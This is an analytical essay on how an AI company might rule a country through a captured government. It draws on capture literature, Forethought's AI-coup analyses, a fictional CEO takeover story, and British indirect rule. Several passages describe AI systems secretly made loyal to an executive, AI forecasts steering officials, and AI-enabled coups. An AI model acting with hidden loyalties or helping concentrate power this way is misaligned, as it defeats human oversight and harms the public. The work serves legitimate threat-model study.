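# Corporate rule through a captured state: how an AI firm could govern while the formal government stays in place

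## What it means to rule through a captured government

In corporate rule through a captured state, a private company decides what a government does without holding public office. The government stays in place, so elections still go ahead, courts hear cases and ministers sign orders.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the idea because a small number of companies now build systems on which governments, armies and businesses rely. One view holds that if one of these companies grew strong enough to rule a country, it would keep the government in place rather than openly push it aside. It would steer officials, supply services that the state cannot do without, and rely on the public's need for its products. This view does not assume that any AI firm has such power today. Judging it requires some vocabulary, mostly from economics and law.

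### The right to decide and the power to decide

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. One of their examples is an outside thesis examiner who takes no interest in the work until the finished document arrives. The examiner has the right to reject it but no time left to investigate, and so usually has to accept it. The student therefore has real authority over the outcome despite having no vote.

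Who actually decides depends mostly on who is better informed. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too badly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability *e*. The subordinate's proposal therefore goes through with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the superior is a minister who learns enough to decide 20 percent of cases herself, and the subordinate is a supplier that learns enough to make a proposal in 90 percent, the supplier's choice prevails 72 percent of the time.

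The minister's expected gain, before subtracting the effort of researching the options herself, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. *E* is the probability that she learns what the options are worth, and *e* is the probability that the supplier does. *B* is the value of her best option, and *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the supplier's favorite option also serves her. Because *α* is above 0, a minister who doesn't know what the options are worth does better by approving the supplier's advice than by choosing at random. A sensible official can therefore keep approving advice she knows is slanted. Aghion and Tirole found that real authority shifts toward the subordinate when the superior is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when several ministries share oversight.

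Their superior can at least overrule them once she knows better. A government that relies on a single supplier may lack even that protection. It may know that the supplier's terms are bad and still be unable to replace the supplier in the time available without serious loss. This dependence is harder to fix than ignorance, because learning the truth does not end it.

The same distinction applies to sovereignty over a whole country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". Authority here means a right to command and be obeyed, which is more than the ability to force people, and in modern states that right comes from some body of law. By this definition, a company that secretly directed a cabinet would not be sovereign, however much it controlled, because nobody acknowledges its right to give orders.

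The legal definition of sovereignty covers only states, which makes it unhelpful for describing who governs in practice. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes sovereignty as a legal institution, open only to states, from sovereignty as a practice, the daily performance of a sovereign's functions, for which states may need private companies. "Sovereign power" can therefore mean the final say over a territory's laws, force and public resources, whether someone holds it in law, in fact or both. A firm that held it only in fact would lack legitimacy, the belief of officials and the public that those who give orders have the right to do so. A firm that rules through a government relies on that government's legitimacy instead.

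### From lobbying to rule

Companies influence governments all the time, and most of that influence falls far short of ruling. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports in *Lobbying in the 21st Century* that lobbying laws usually define lobbying as communication with a public official to influence legislation, policy or administrative decisions. Its *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025) accepts that firms have legitimate interests in the rules of their markets and expertise that policymakers need. Their engagement becomes a problem when it is excessive, opaque or manipulative.

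Regulatory capture is a narrower and more serious charge. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the term for cases where an industry deliberately acts to turn regulation, repeatedly, from the public interest toward its own, so merely profiting from a rule doesn't count. To prove capture, a critic has to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of that move.

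Capture is hard to prove, as a letter from 1892 shows. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that "the part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view, not that it did.

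They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains something from the regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new agency. They suspect that most capture is weak.

Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day*, described state capture by firms in the former communist economies that shaped laws and regulations to their own advantage. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, extends the idea to three areas: the making of law and policy, its execution by ministries and agencies, and the bodies that should hold power to account, such as courts, auditors and the press. Captors seek control over appointments and public money as well as rules. Some captors are politicians, and in many recent cases politicians have led and business has followed.

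A government can be captured without anyone breaking the law or cancelling elections. Saunders and Malone (2025), in *State Capture*, observe that institutions can serve private interests while voting continues, and that the methods range from bribery to lawful campaign support. Daniel Kaufmann, one of the economists who introduced the concept, explained for Results for Development that capture can be entirely legal because the captors get the law changed to permit what they do.

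These forms of influence fit on one scale, ordered by how much real authority has left public hands.

| Step | What must be true | Who has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | A firm argues its case, and officials can refuse at little cost | Officials |
| Contracting | The government buys a service, and can inspect the work, set terms and change supplier | Officials, as far as their knowledge goes |
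| Regulatory capture | An industry deliberately and repeatedly turns an agency's rules or enforcement to its own benefit | The industry, in one field of policy |
| State capture | Private actors shape laws, appointments and spending to their benefit, across institutions | The captors, on matters they care about |
| Full rule through the state | A firm has the final say over laws, force and public resources, and keeps it when officials object or lose office | The firm, while ministers, legislatures and courts keep formal authority |

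A firm can gain power over a government without building it up step by step. If the government can no longer end its contract with the firm, the firm has leverage over many other matters, even if it has never paid a bribe or won over a regulator.

Writers on AI blur the last step most often. Captors usually want particular things from the state, such as contracts, licenses or immunity from prosecution, and they get them through cooperative officeholders, so the arrangement may collapse if those officeholders lose their posts. If a new president can throw the firm out, it had captured part of the state but did not govern. A firm rules if it still makes the decisions after voters replace the president, and can do so even on questions in which it has no commercial stake.

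### Three levers and one restraint

The thesis about AI firms can now take a more exact form. A firm strong enough to rule would use three levers.

- **Steering officials.** The firm gains real authority over people who keep their formal authority, through advice, money, future jobs or the systems on which they do their work.
- **Supplying essential services.** The state comes to need the firm in order to function, so that a threat to withdraw, or merely the thought of one, shapes what ministers will ask for.
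- **Public dependence.** Citizens and businesses need the firm's products too, and a government that punished the firm would hurt its own voters.

In this thesis, the firm also leaves the formal government in place. It does not openly replace the government, which would mean that the company or its leader took over public functions and displaced the existing authorities. In the most extreme version, a chief executive directs a head of government without holding public office.

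This idea combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the levers are strong enough to get a firm to the bottom row of the table. The second is that a firm that could get there would prefer to keep the government. History might support the second claim but not the first, if private powers preferred to work through existing rulers whenever they could but companies without armies never got beyond state capture.

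### Why AI firms come into it

A frontier AI firm develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyze documents and carry out long tasks across many fields. A California law enacted in September 2025 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the law's duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the computing threshold nor the revenue threshold measures a company's political power.

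In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power, following the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, even against resistance. They warn that a company that controls AI infrastructure essential to governments and critical industries could dictate terms and resist regulation. AI might also take over work that rulers have always needed many people to do. Those people can check a ruler's power by refusing to carry out orders, and that check would be lost if software loyal to one company did the work instead.

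The figures show that control of AI computing is highly concentrated, though not always in the firms that build the models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. A frontier developer that rents its computers from one of these companies depends on that supplier, so anyone who can put pressure on the supplier, including a government, can use it to put pressure on the developer.

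*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, the British trading corporation that kept its own army. It argues that the modern firms have more cultural and political influence than the company did, though they may lack its economic or military weight. The lack of an army is a large gap if the comparison is used to explain how a firm could rule.

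### Three views of where power is going

Ian Bremmer, president of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks capture is already under way. In 2021 he described Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as "techno-utopians" who believed technology might make governments obsolete. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) and his summary of that essay, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he says the same men have gone from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it. He gives three reasons for the change. AI and other frontier technologies cannot reach full scale without state support, rivalry between great powers has made controlling public power more rewarding, and some of these leaders have turned against democracy.

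Bremmer's main example is Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. The episode fits state capture better than rule, because Musk's authority came from a president who could take it back. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that Musk's stay in offices beside the White House was brief. Bremmer's first reason also partly weakens his argument, since a firm that cannot grow without the state's help depends on the state.

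Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, reject the picture of a contest in which one side's gain must be the other's loss. They sort dealings between states and AI firms into four modes: a state can strengthen or weaken firms, and a firm can strengthen or weaken a state. Each mode has political, economic and technical mechanisms, and each gets a case:

- The US government strengthened its AI firms by cutting regulation and backing Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers.
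- The European Union weakened firms with audits, disclosure duties and heavy fines.
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek strengthened its government by supporting censorship and surveillance.
- Meta weakened the American state when its platforms carried Russian interference in the 2016 election.

The framework classifies these effects but does not measure them. Singh and Reuel say that they often cannot tell whether a company meant to undermine a state, and a finding of capture would need to show that intent. Their most useful point for the thesis, made among the limitations, is that a firm that helps a government with surveillance adds to state power at first, but the government may come to need the firm's technology in order to govern. The second lever would look like this in its early years, when the state would be stronger and satisfied with the firm's service.

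Other writers think talk of corporate power underrates governments. Bronwen Maddox, director of the London policy institute Chatham House, pointed in 2024 to India's frequent internet shutdowns and to American export controls that affect where chip companies build their factories. She did not go as far as saying that states had won, and she conceded that they tend to respond late to AI and with poor staffing. The political scientist Daniel Drezner was blunter in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, written in late 2022. He argued that China had tightened its hold on its technology sector, that Washington had restricted chip sales against the interests of Apple and Intel, and that people should never underestimate "the structural dependence of capital on the state."

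Drezner's examples are good evidence against the idea that companies will replace states, but weaker evidence against capture. A government that can ban products, block sales and shut down networks is more valuable to control because it has those powers. His examples do show that a firm with no force of its own takes a risk when it leaves such a government in place.

Past cases, from the princely courts of British India to the South African presidency, can help show how much risk a formal government poses to those who rule through it. In each case it matters who held each kind of power, because influence over officials, control of a vital service and a hold on the public often belonged to different people. It also matters who commanded the soldiers and police, since advice backed by an army is harder to refuse than advice backed by a contract. Finally, it matters how the arrangement ended.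 The formal government was a danger to those ruling through it where voters, courts or prosecutors used their formal authority to take back real authority, but not much of one where only war, bankruptcy or an outside power dislodged them.

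## Why a powerful AI firm might leave the government in place

A company strong enough to rule might keep the formal government for four reasons: people already obey it, openly seizing power could end in ruin, the state's machinery would be expensive to rebuild, and officeholders take the blame when things go wrong. More capable AI would weaken some of these reasons much more than others.

### Obedience belongs to the office

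An army captain follows the government's orders partly because she believes it has the right to give them and partly because she expects her colleagues to follow them. If the head of an AI company declared himself in charge, she would have no legal reason to obey him and would expect her colleagues to ignore him.

Her expectations of her colleagues may matter more than her own beliefs. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought explained coups with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so during a coup they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore take over radio stations, announce that they have already won, and call meetings of senior officers at which nobody dares to object. A tenth of an army can succeed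 this way even if the rest would prefer the old government, because no unit knows what the others will do.

A sitting government already has these expectations on its side, and a firm that steers a minister benefits from them. The minister's order arrives through the usual channels, so the people who receive it don't have to guess who will win.

Even armies, which can take power by force, often want the authority of civilian institutions. The political scientist Samuel Finer, quoted in *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (1994), thought the puzzle was why armies ever stay out of politics, given their weapons and organization. Part of the answer is that officers cannot run a country alone. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) reviewed decades of research in *Military Rule* and reported that regimes run by a group of officers don't last as long as democracies or other kinds of autocracy. Such regimes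 need the existing civil service and civilian allies. About 60 percent of dictators who took power by force later founded a supporting party or allied with an existing one. Regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long, on average, as those without one, though leaders who were already secure may have found it easier to build a party.

Some officers went further and left most of the governing to civilians. In *Ruling But Not Governing*, Steven Cook studied the militaries of Egypt, Algeria and Turkey and argued that their officers had an interest in a facade of democracy, because elections, competing parties and a somewhat freer press helped the system last. This is good evidence that people with real authority may prefer to leave formal authority to others. But those officers could risk letting civilians hold office because they commanded the army, and a company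 would have to take that risk without one.

### What an open seizure puts at risk

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide registry, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, 408 failed attempts, and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. About 54 percent of the attempts succeeded. A company should expect to do worse, because people who stage coups usually have troops and choose when to act. There are very few recorded cases of companies staging coups. Davidson's main example was an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country, and even that company relied on soldiers to carry it out.

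If an attempt to replace the government failed, prosecutors could charge the company's leaders, the government could nationalize the firm, and rival firms would be eager to take over its contracts. Success would also be dangerous. Geddes and colleagues suggest that military strongmen cling to power partly because they fear exile, prison or assassination if they lose it. Officers who rule as a group often negotiate a return to the barracks. A chief executive who had declared himself head of state would be in a position closer to the strongman's, since he could hardly negotiate a return to running his company.

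The company's home government is also far better armed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a developer that is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental work, and that might then outgrow every existing power. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to become a de facto world government than a government project or an international consortium, because the company's own state starts with much more force, can monitor it, and can take it over once the danger is clear. Foreign governments that feared domination might also steal the technology or attack it.

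Forethought describes the note as work in progress. The note's reasoning also counts against quiet capture, because a state that can seize a company can do so as soon as someone in authority realizes that ministers are taking the company's orders. Capture is safer for the company than a coup only while the people who could stop it fail to notice, or decide that they need the company too much to act.

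### Machinery worth keeping, and someone to blame

A government collects taxes, settles disputes, issues money and commands the police. A company that displaced it would have to do all this itself, or persuade the government's employees to keep working for a ruler whose authority many people rejected. It would also undermine its own wealth, because its patents, its data center leases and its customers' duty to pay all depend on courts whose rulings people accept.

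In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines a firm that finds the government more useful intact. In her scenario, a council of US officials and AI executives oversees all American AI development, and by 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company control of 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's AI-generated forecasts predict economic collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly, but "they don't need to", because their systems already shape every major decision. Hadshar invented the story to make the danger concrete. It illustrates how such an arrangement might work but isn't evidence that one is likely.

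A firm that keeps the government in place also has someone else to take the blame for failures. Voters angry about unemployment or a botched emergency can remove the ministers without reducing the company's power. Richard Olney's advice to the railroads in 1892, to use their regulator rather than abolish it, followed the same logic on a smaller scale. But officials who take the blame for a company's decisions have a motive to expose the company's role, especially once they are about to lose their jobs anyway.

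### A shogun behind the president

The fullest account of such a takeover by an AI firm is a piece of fiction. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, Alex Kastner made four assumptions:

- Developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals a system really has remains difficult, so nobody catches the plot in progress.
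- One company, in one country, has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

Kastner concedes that it is awkward to assume both that developers can set an AI system's goals and that nobody can check those goals. A developer who cannot inspect the result has little reason to be confident in it.

The story begins in July 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive expects the government to realize how important AI is, and he fears that it will nationalize the company, regulate it out of existence or use its technology for politicians' own ends. He secretly has the company's AI systems made loyal to him, and the government later relies on those systems without knowing where their loyalty lies. The president steps in and creates an oversight committee that strips the executive of his special access. But the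 committee takes its advice from his AI, and it successfully lobbies the government to merge rival American projects into OpenBrain's.

An ally of the executive wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself. By the end he resembles a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him, and the two countries' leaders then hold a ceremonial meeting to approve the terms. The public gets used to the change in stages, as he solves a crisis the president has mishandled and Congress backs down from a disastrous law at his urging.

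Kastner writes that the executive could probably use his influence over the military's AI systems to stage a coup, but that this might still bring "a lot of unnecessary turmoil and pushback". The executive therefore keeps the government because that is less trouble, though he may eventually tire of the charade and take formal power too.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over. These guesses cover every route to dictatorship, including open coups, so they are not estimates for this scenario or for rule through a captured government in general.

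Kastner also thinks an alert government could prevent such a plot, starting with rules that force AI companies to be open about what happens inside them. The executive also couldn't tell from the outside whether his AI was serving him or was using him and would later turn on him, so he would need to be unreasonably sure of its loyalty before he started.

### What it costs to steer an official

Kastner's executive relies heavily on persuasion, but companies also have cruder methods. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) bases its model of political influence on the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials between a bribe and a bullet ("silver or lead"). Earlier models had mostly assumed that interest groups only offer rewards.

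Suppose an official would need a bribe of 10 to do a company a favor, given her conscience and the risk of getting caught. If the company can also threaten her with a loss of 6 for refusing, a bribe of 4 is enough. The company pays to carry out the threat only if she refuses. Threats therefore make influence cheaper, so companies pursue favors that were too small to be worth buying with bribes alone, and capture becomes more common.

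Dal Bó and colleagues count smear campaigns and lawsuits as threats, along with violence, and note that seven of Russia's eight largest industrial groups in the 1990s had significant media interests. An AI firm could threaten to let a ministry's service lapse, or to fund the minister's opponent at the next election. Small donations and few known bribes are therefore weak evidence that a company has little influence. Their model also predicts that able people will avoid public office when officials face such threats. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a less able minister learns less for herself, so she approves more of the supplier's proposals.

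Italian data support part of this. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) summarizes a study by Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín, who compared towns just above and just below 5,000 residents. The law pays mayors and other municipal executives 28.6 percent more in towns above that line. The better-paid officials ran cleaner procurement, but they were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer attacks by criminals. When bribery became harder, criminal groups turned to force. AI firms are not the mafia, but the general point that a group can switch from bribes to threats carries over.

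### When restraint pays

A small calculation can combine the reasons for leaving the government in place. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no source.

Let *V* be the value to a firm of ruling outright. An open seizure succeeds with probability *q*, and if it fails the firm loses *L*. The expected payoff is

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*L*.

Capture succeeds with probability *p*. It brings only a share *s* of the full value, because the firm has to humor the officials it works through, and if it fails the firm suffers a smaller loss, *l*. The expected payoff is

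*p* × *sV* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *L* is 200, since the firm's leaders could lose their company and their freedom if a seizure failed. Suppose also that *p* and *s* are both 0.6, and that *l* is 20, to cover lost contracts and fines. Capture is then worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 20, which is 28. Open seizure is worth 300*q* − 200, so it beats capture only if *q* is above 0.76. A firm that attempted open seizure with the 54 percent success rate in the Cline Center's registry would expect to lose 38.

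For a firm, attempting capture is better than doing nothing if the chance of success is above 25 percent, while open seizure requires a chance of about 67 percent. A firm could therefore have reason to attempt capture long before it had reason to attempt a coup.

Open seizure becomes more attractive as the firm grows stronger. If the chance of success rises to 90 percent for capture and 95 percent for open seizure, capture is worth 52 and open seizure 85. A very strong firm might also have less to fear from failure, because fewer people could punish it. If *L* falls from 200 to 50 and the other original numbers stay the same, open seizure is worth more than capture whenever *q* is above 0.52. Because the firm has less reason for restraint as it gains strength, its good behavior while weak is little evidence of what it would do later.

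The firm's restraint could last if officials complied so completely that *s* came close to 1, because the firm would then gain almost nothing by ruling openly. Kastner's executive is in roughly this position. But the government he keeps has no power over him and survives only while he finds it useful.

### The case for an open coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the best argument that a firm might not bother with a captured government. Rulers still depend on people who can refuse their orders, above all in the army. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If AI systems and robots replaced soldiers, civil servants and workers, a ruler would no longer need anyone's consent. Strikes would achieve little, and AI could run the tax office.

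That would remove two of the four reasons for keeping the government: obedience and the effort of rebuilding. Forethought names three sources of danger: AI workforces that answer to a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful models. All three require AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025. A coup that used robots in place of soldiers would also need a lot of hardware.

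In one of Forethought's fictional examples, a company automates its own research, then most other work, and builds a vast base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build armed drones and declares himself acting head of state. He acts because the company now stands to lose by waiting. In the invented numbers above, suppose the firm would certainly lose 100 to a breakup. Open seizure then beats waiting once its chance of success passes one in three. A government that moves too late against a very strong firm could provoke the coup it wanted to prevent.

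There are good replies to this case, some from Davidson himself. He expects that even a president with a loyal robot army would use no more force than necessary, because a ruler benefits when people see his leadership as legitimate. A chief executive has a much weaker claim to office, so he needs a lawful front more. A president can also gather power openly and call it his right, whereas a company has to hide its plans, perhaps for years, from its own staff and outside testers. Armed forces use many different systems, and military contractors may review the designs. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup. He attributed this to soldiers' loyalty to the law and competition among suppliers, both of which AI could change.

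Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whether by a president or a company, at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". Kastner's executive depends on hidden loyalties just as the quiet route does, so the need for secrecy is not a reason to prefer the quiet route. If outsiders learned to detect these loyalties, both plots would fail at the same point.

### How far influence can carry a firm

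Some readers who replied to Kastner doubted that subtle influence could put anyone in charge of a country. One critic argued that slanted news feeds and minor sabotage of opponents would multiply an executive's odds of taking over by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. Many capable people compete hard for power, and the losers would notice a large shift toward one man. The critic doubted that TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, whatever it did with its recommendations. Another reader pointed out that nudging large groups of people is a different skill from getting a particular person to do a particular thing.

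Kastner replied that the AI in the story is far better at politics than any human. He thought even AI at the level of the best human politicians might be enough, if it knew what everyone involved wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. The executive also starts out rich and famous. The first critic accepted that AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed. So they mostly disagree about how good AI will become at politics and how much even the best politician could achieve.

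Existing evidence does not settle whether a firm could rule by persuasion alone. In the AXRP interview, Davidson and his host discussed an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on a Reddit debating forum, where, as Davidson remembered it, AI-written comments ranked near the top for persuasiveness. Changing a stranger's mind in an online argument is very different from getting a defense minister to sign an order. If the critics are right that persuasion would not be enough, a firm would have to rely much more on services that the state cannot replace.

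### A firm that only wants profit

A firm that already has the contracts and permits it wants gains little from deciding school policy or pension ages, yet all of these scenarios assume that somebody at the company wants to rule. The interest group in Dal Bó and colleagues' model wants one favor and weighs its value against the cost of getting it. The earlier calculation also left out the profits a firm puts at risk when it tries to capture the state. If ordinary business were safely worth 40, capture at 28 would be a bad investment.

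This objection makes deliberate rule less likely, but not impossible. Kastner's executive first acts because he fears losing his company, and a leader who cared only about profit would share that fear. Davidson thinks executives are likely to take small steps toward greater influence, and he cited changes to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, that in his view made it promote Musk's politics. He was less sure that any executive would take an egregious step. Directors and shareholders might restrain an ambitious chief executive, but Forethought warns that he could outwit them, collude with them or, once he had AGI, ignore them.

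A government could also come to serve AI companies without any of them planning it. Hadshar points out that governments now have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue while the government made policy mostly to suit the companies. That would be state capture but not full rule, since ministers would still decide the many questions that did not affect the companies' income.

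## British indirect rule in India, Egypt and Nigeria

Britain governed large parts of its empire through local rulers who kept their thrones, courts and tax collectors. Under this method, called indirect rule, a British official gave the ruler advice that the ruler was not really free to refuse. Britain often had the strength to remove these rulers, so its record is good evidence on whether a power that could replace a government would choose to keep it.

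### The princes of India

In 1910 Britain recognized about 680 princely states in India, each under a hereditary king. They covered about 45 percent of India's area and had 23 percent of its population, according to *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010). Some consisted of a few villages. Hyderabad, the largest, was slightly bigger than the United Kingdom is today.

After British victories in 1817 and 1818, the Indian states accepted Britain as the "paramount power". They could no longer declare war, deal with other states or employ Europeans without British permission. Many signed treaties that limited the size of their armies, and several had British troops on their territory. Most paid tribute, which took up to 28 percent of revenue in the states Iyer studied. Kings kept control of most internal affairs, and the highest-ranking rulers could sentence their own subjects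 to death, but not British subjects.

At the larger courts Britain kept a resident, an official whose post dated from the East India Company. The Spectator reported in April 1884 that at Hyderabad, Britain expected a prime minister it could broadly approve of and left the rest of the administration to Indians. It said the resident would not censure the nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, for ordering an arrest or an execution on plausible grounds. Because Britain had influence over the choice of prime minister, the resident did not have to supervise thousands of administrative decisions.

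Britain also had a say in who inherited the princes' thrones. Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognize adopted heirs and annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir. The princes hated this "doctrine of lapse", but when Indian soldiers in the British army mutinied in 1857, many princes sent troops to help the British. Britain then gave up annexation and promised to recognize adopted heirs.

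That protected the dynasties, but not individual kings. Britain reserved the right to step in against serious misrule, and between 1858 and 1947 it deposed rulers in 21 of the 71 states in Iyer's data. It usually put a son, brother or cousin on the throne. Sometimes it ran the state through a British administrator or a council of regency before letting a king take over again.

### Did the princes govern better?

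A simple comparison of princely and British districts is misleading because the British took the better farmland. Iyer addressed this problem using the doctrine of lapse, under which Britain could annex a state whose ruler died without a natural heir. While Dalhousie was in office, the rulers of eight states died without one, and Britain permanently annexed four of those states. It annexed only three of the other 65. A death without an heir in those years therefore made direct rule far more likely, but there is little reason to think it would otherwise affect how many schools a district had a century later. Iyer used these deaths as an instrumental variable, a near-accident that lets a researcher separate the effect of direct rule from that of good land.

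In India's 1981 and 1991 censuses, districts that Britain had ruled directly had 37 percent fewer villages with middle schools, 46 percent fewer with good roads and 70 percent fewer with small health centers than districts it had ruled indirectly. In the early 1990s, the directly ruled districts also had poverty rates nearly 40 percent higher and infant mortality a third higher.

After 1858, when Britain no longer annexed states whose rulers died without an heir, such deaths produced no significant overall gap in public services. This supports Iyer's reading, but her estimate rests on only four annexed states, and the overall result was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance in a test designed for small samples.

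The gap did not last either. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, extended the data by twenty years. The estimated shortfall in middle schools fell only from 8.8 to 8.0 percentage points between 1991 and 2001, but by 2011 it was below one point, and the shortfall in roads had disappeared. Iyer and Weir credit government programs that aimed to equalize access. Studies of other outcomes disagree. Kundu and Vats (2025), in *The Geography of Corporate Investment*, found investment 8 to 10 percent lower in directly ruled areas, while other work that Iyer and Weir cite found more private investment there.

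Iyer suggests that the kings had better incentives than British officials. A typical state had four or five kings between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general. In 1936, two-thirds of British India's district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. Britain could depose a king who ruled badly, but it usually transferred bad district officers to other posts. States where Britain had deposed a ruler for misrule did no better in later years than directly ruled districts.

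Iyer compared two kinds of British control, so the study doesn't show how Indians would have fared without either. It does suggest that a government that answers to an outside power can provide decent schools and roads. Good services are therefore poor evidence that a government is free of outside control.

### Ministers who had to take advice

British troops occupied Egypt in 1882. The country formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, under a hereditary governor, the khedive, who had his own cabinet. *Europe and Africa* recounts that the British envoy Lord Dufferin put European advisers into every branch of the administration but left all public posts to Egyptians. The advisers had no legal standing and answered to the British consul-general in Cairo. Egypt also had an assembly and a legislative council, but according to Country Studies the government did not have to follow their advice.

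In January 1884 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, instructed the consul-general in Egypt, Sir Evelyn Baring (later Lord Cromer), that Egyptian ministers and provincial governors must follow British advice or leave office. This applied to important questions affecting Egypt's administration and safety. The British government confirmed to Parliament in 1903 that this was still its policy (Hansard, 1903). The policy lapsed only after Britain declared Egypt independent in 1922, when a minister told Parliament that the declaration replaced any earlier instructions that conflicted with it (Hansard, 1922).

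Under the Granville doctrine, an Egyptian minister had to follow British advice or resign. Unlike the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, he had to do this even if he knew the advice was bad. Britain could get its way without persuading him or annexing Egypt, as long as it could find another Egyptian willing to take the job.

The doctrine faced its hardest test in January 1893, which Cromer (1915) describes in detail in *Abbas II*. The khedive, Abbas II, was eighteen and resented British control. His prime minister, Mustapha Fehmi, was seriously ill. When a palace secretary pressed Fehmi to resign, he replied that the khedive had better consult Cromer first. Abbas dismissed Fehmi and the ministers of finance and justice, and chose a new prime minister.

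Cromer told senior British officials not to recognize the new ministers and asked London for support. The British cabinet replied that it expected Egypt to consult it about such changes and that it would not approve Khedive Abbas's choice. Three days after the dismissals, the two sides made a deal. Abbas dropped his candidate and appointed another man, and Cromer did not insist on reinstating Mustapha Fehmi. Abbas also had to declare, in words Cromer dictated, that he would "always most willingly adopt the advice" of the British government on important questions. Unrest followed, and Cromer requested and received more troops.

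Cromer published this account just after Britain had deposed Abbas for siding with its enemies in the First World War, so he had a motive to make the khedive look foolish. He was franker about the system itself, which he called very artificial. It relied on a good understanding between a few Egyptians and a few British officials. He had also given way in several small disputes before the crisis, partly to be in a stronger position when a big one came.

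When Britain formally took control of Egypt in 1914, it declared a protectorate instead of annexing the country, and put another member of the ruling family on the throne. Cromer approved, writing that Egyptians had developed some national feeling for the dynasty and that a Muslim head of state would reconcile Muslim opinion. He also admitted that the British garrisons did much to keep Egypt quiet, though he gave more credit to low taxes.

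### Lugard's emirs

Frederick Lugard, high commissioner of Northern Nigeria from 1900 to 1906, turned indirect rule into a formal system. The region's emirs were Muslim rulers, mostly from the Fulani people, whose ancestors had conquered the older Hausa kingdoms early in the nineteenth century. British troops took the cities of Kano and Sokoto in 1903, and Lugard then left most of the emirs' government in place. Perham (1937), in *Native Administration in Nigeria*, records that Lugard wanted the emirs to keep their pomp and ceremony. He told them that the country had one government, not two, and that they and the British each did part of its work.

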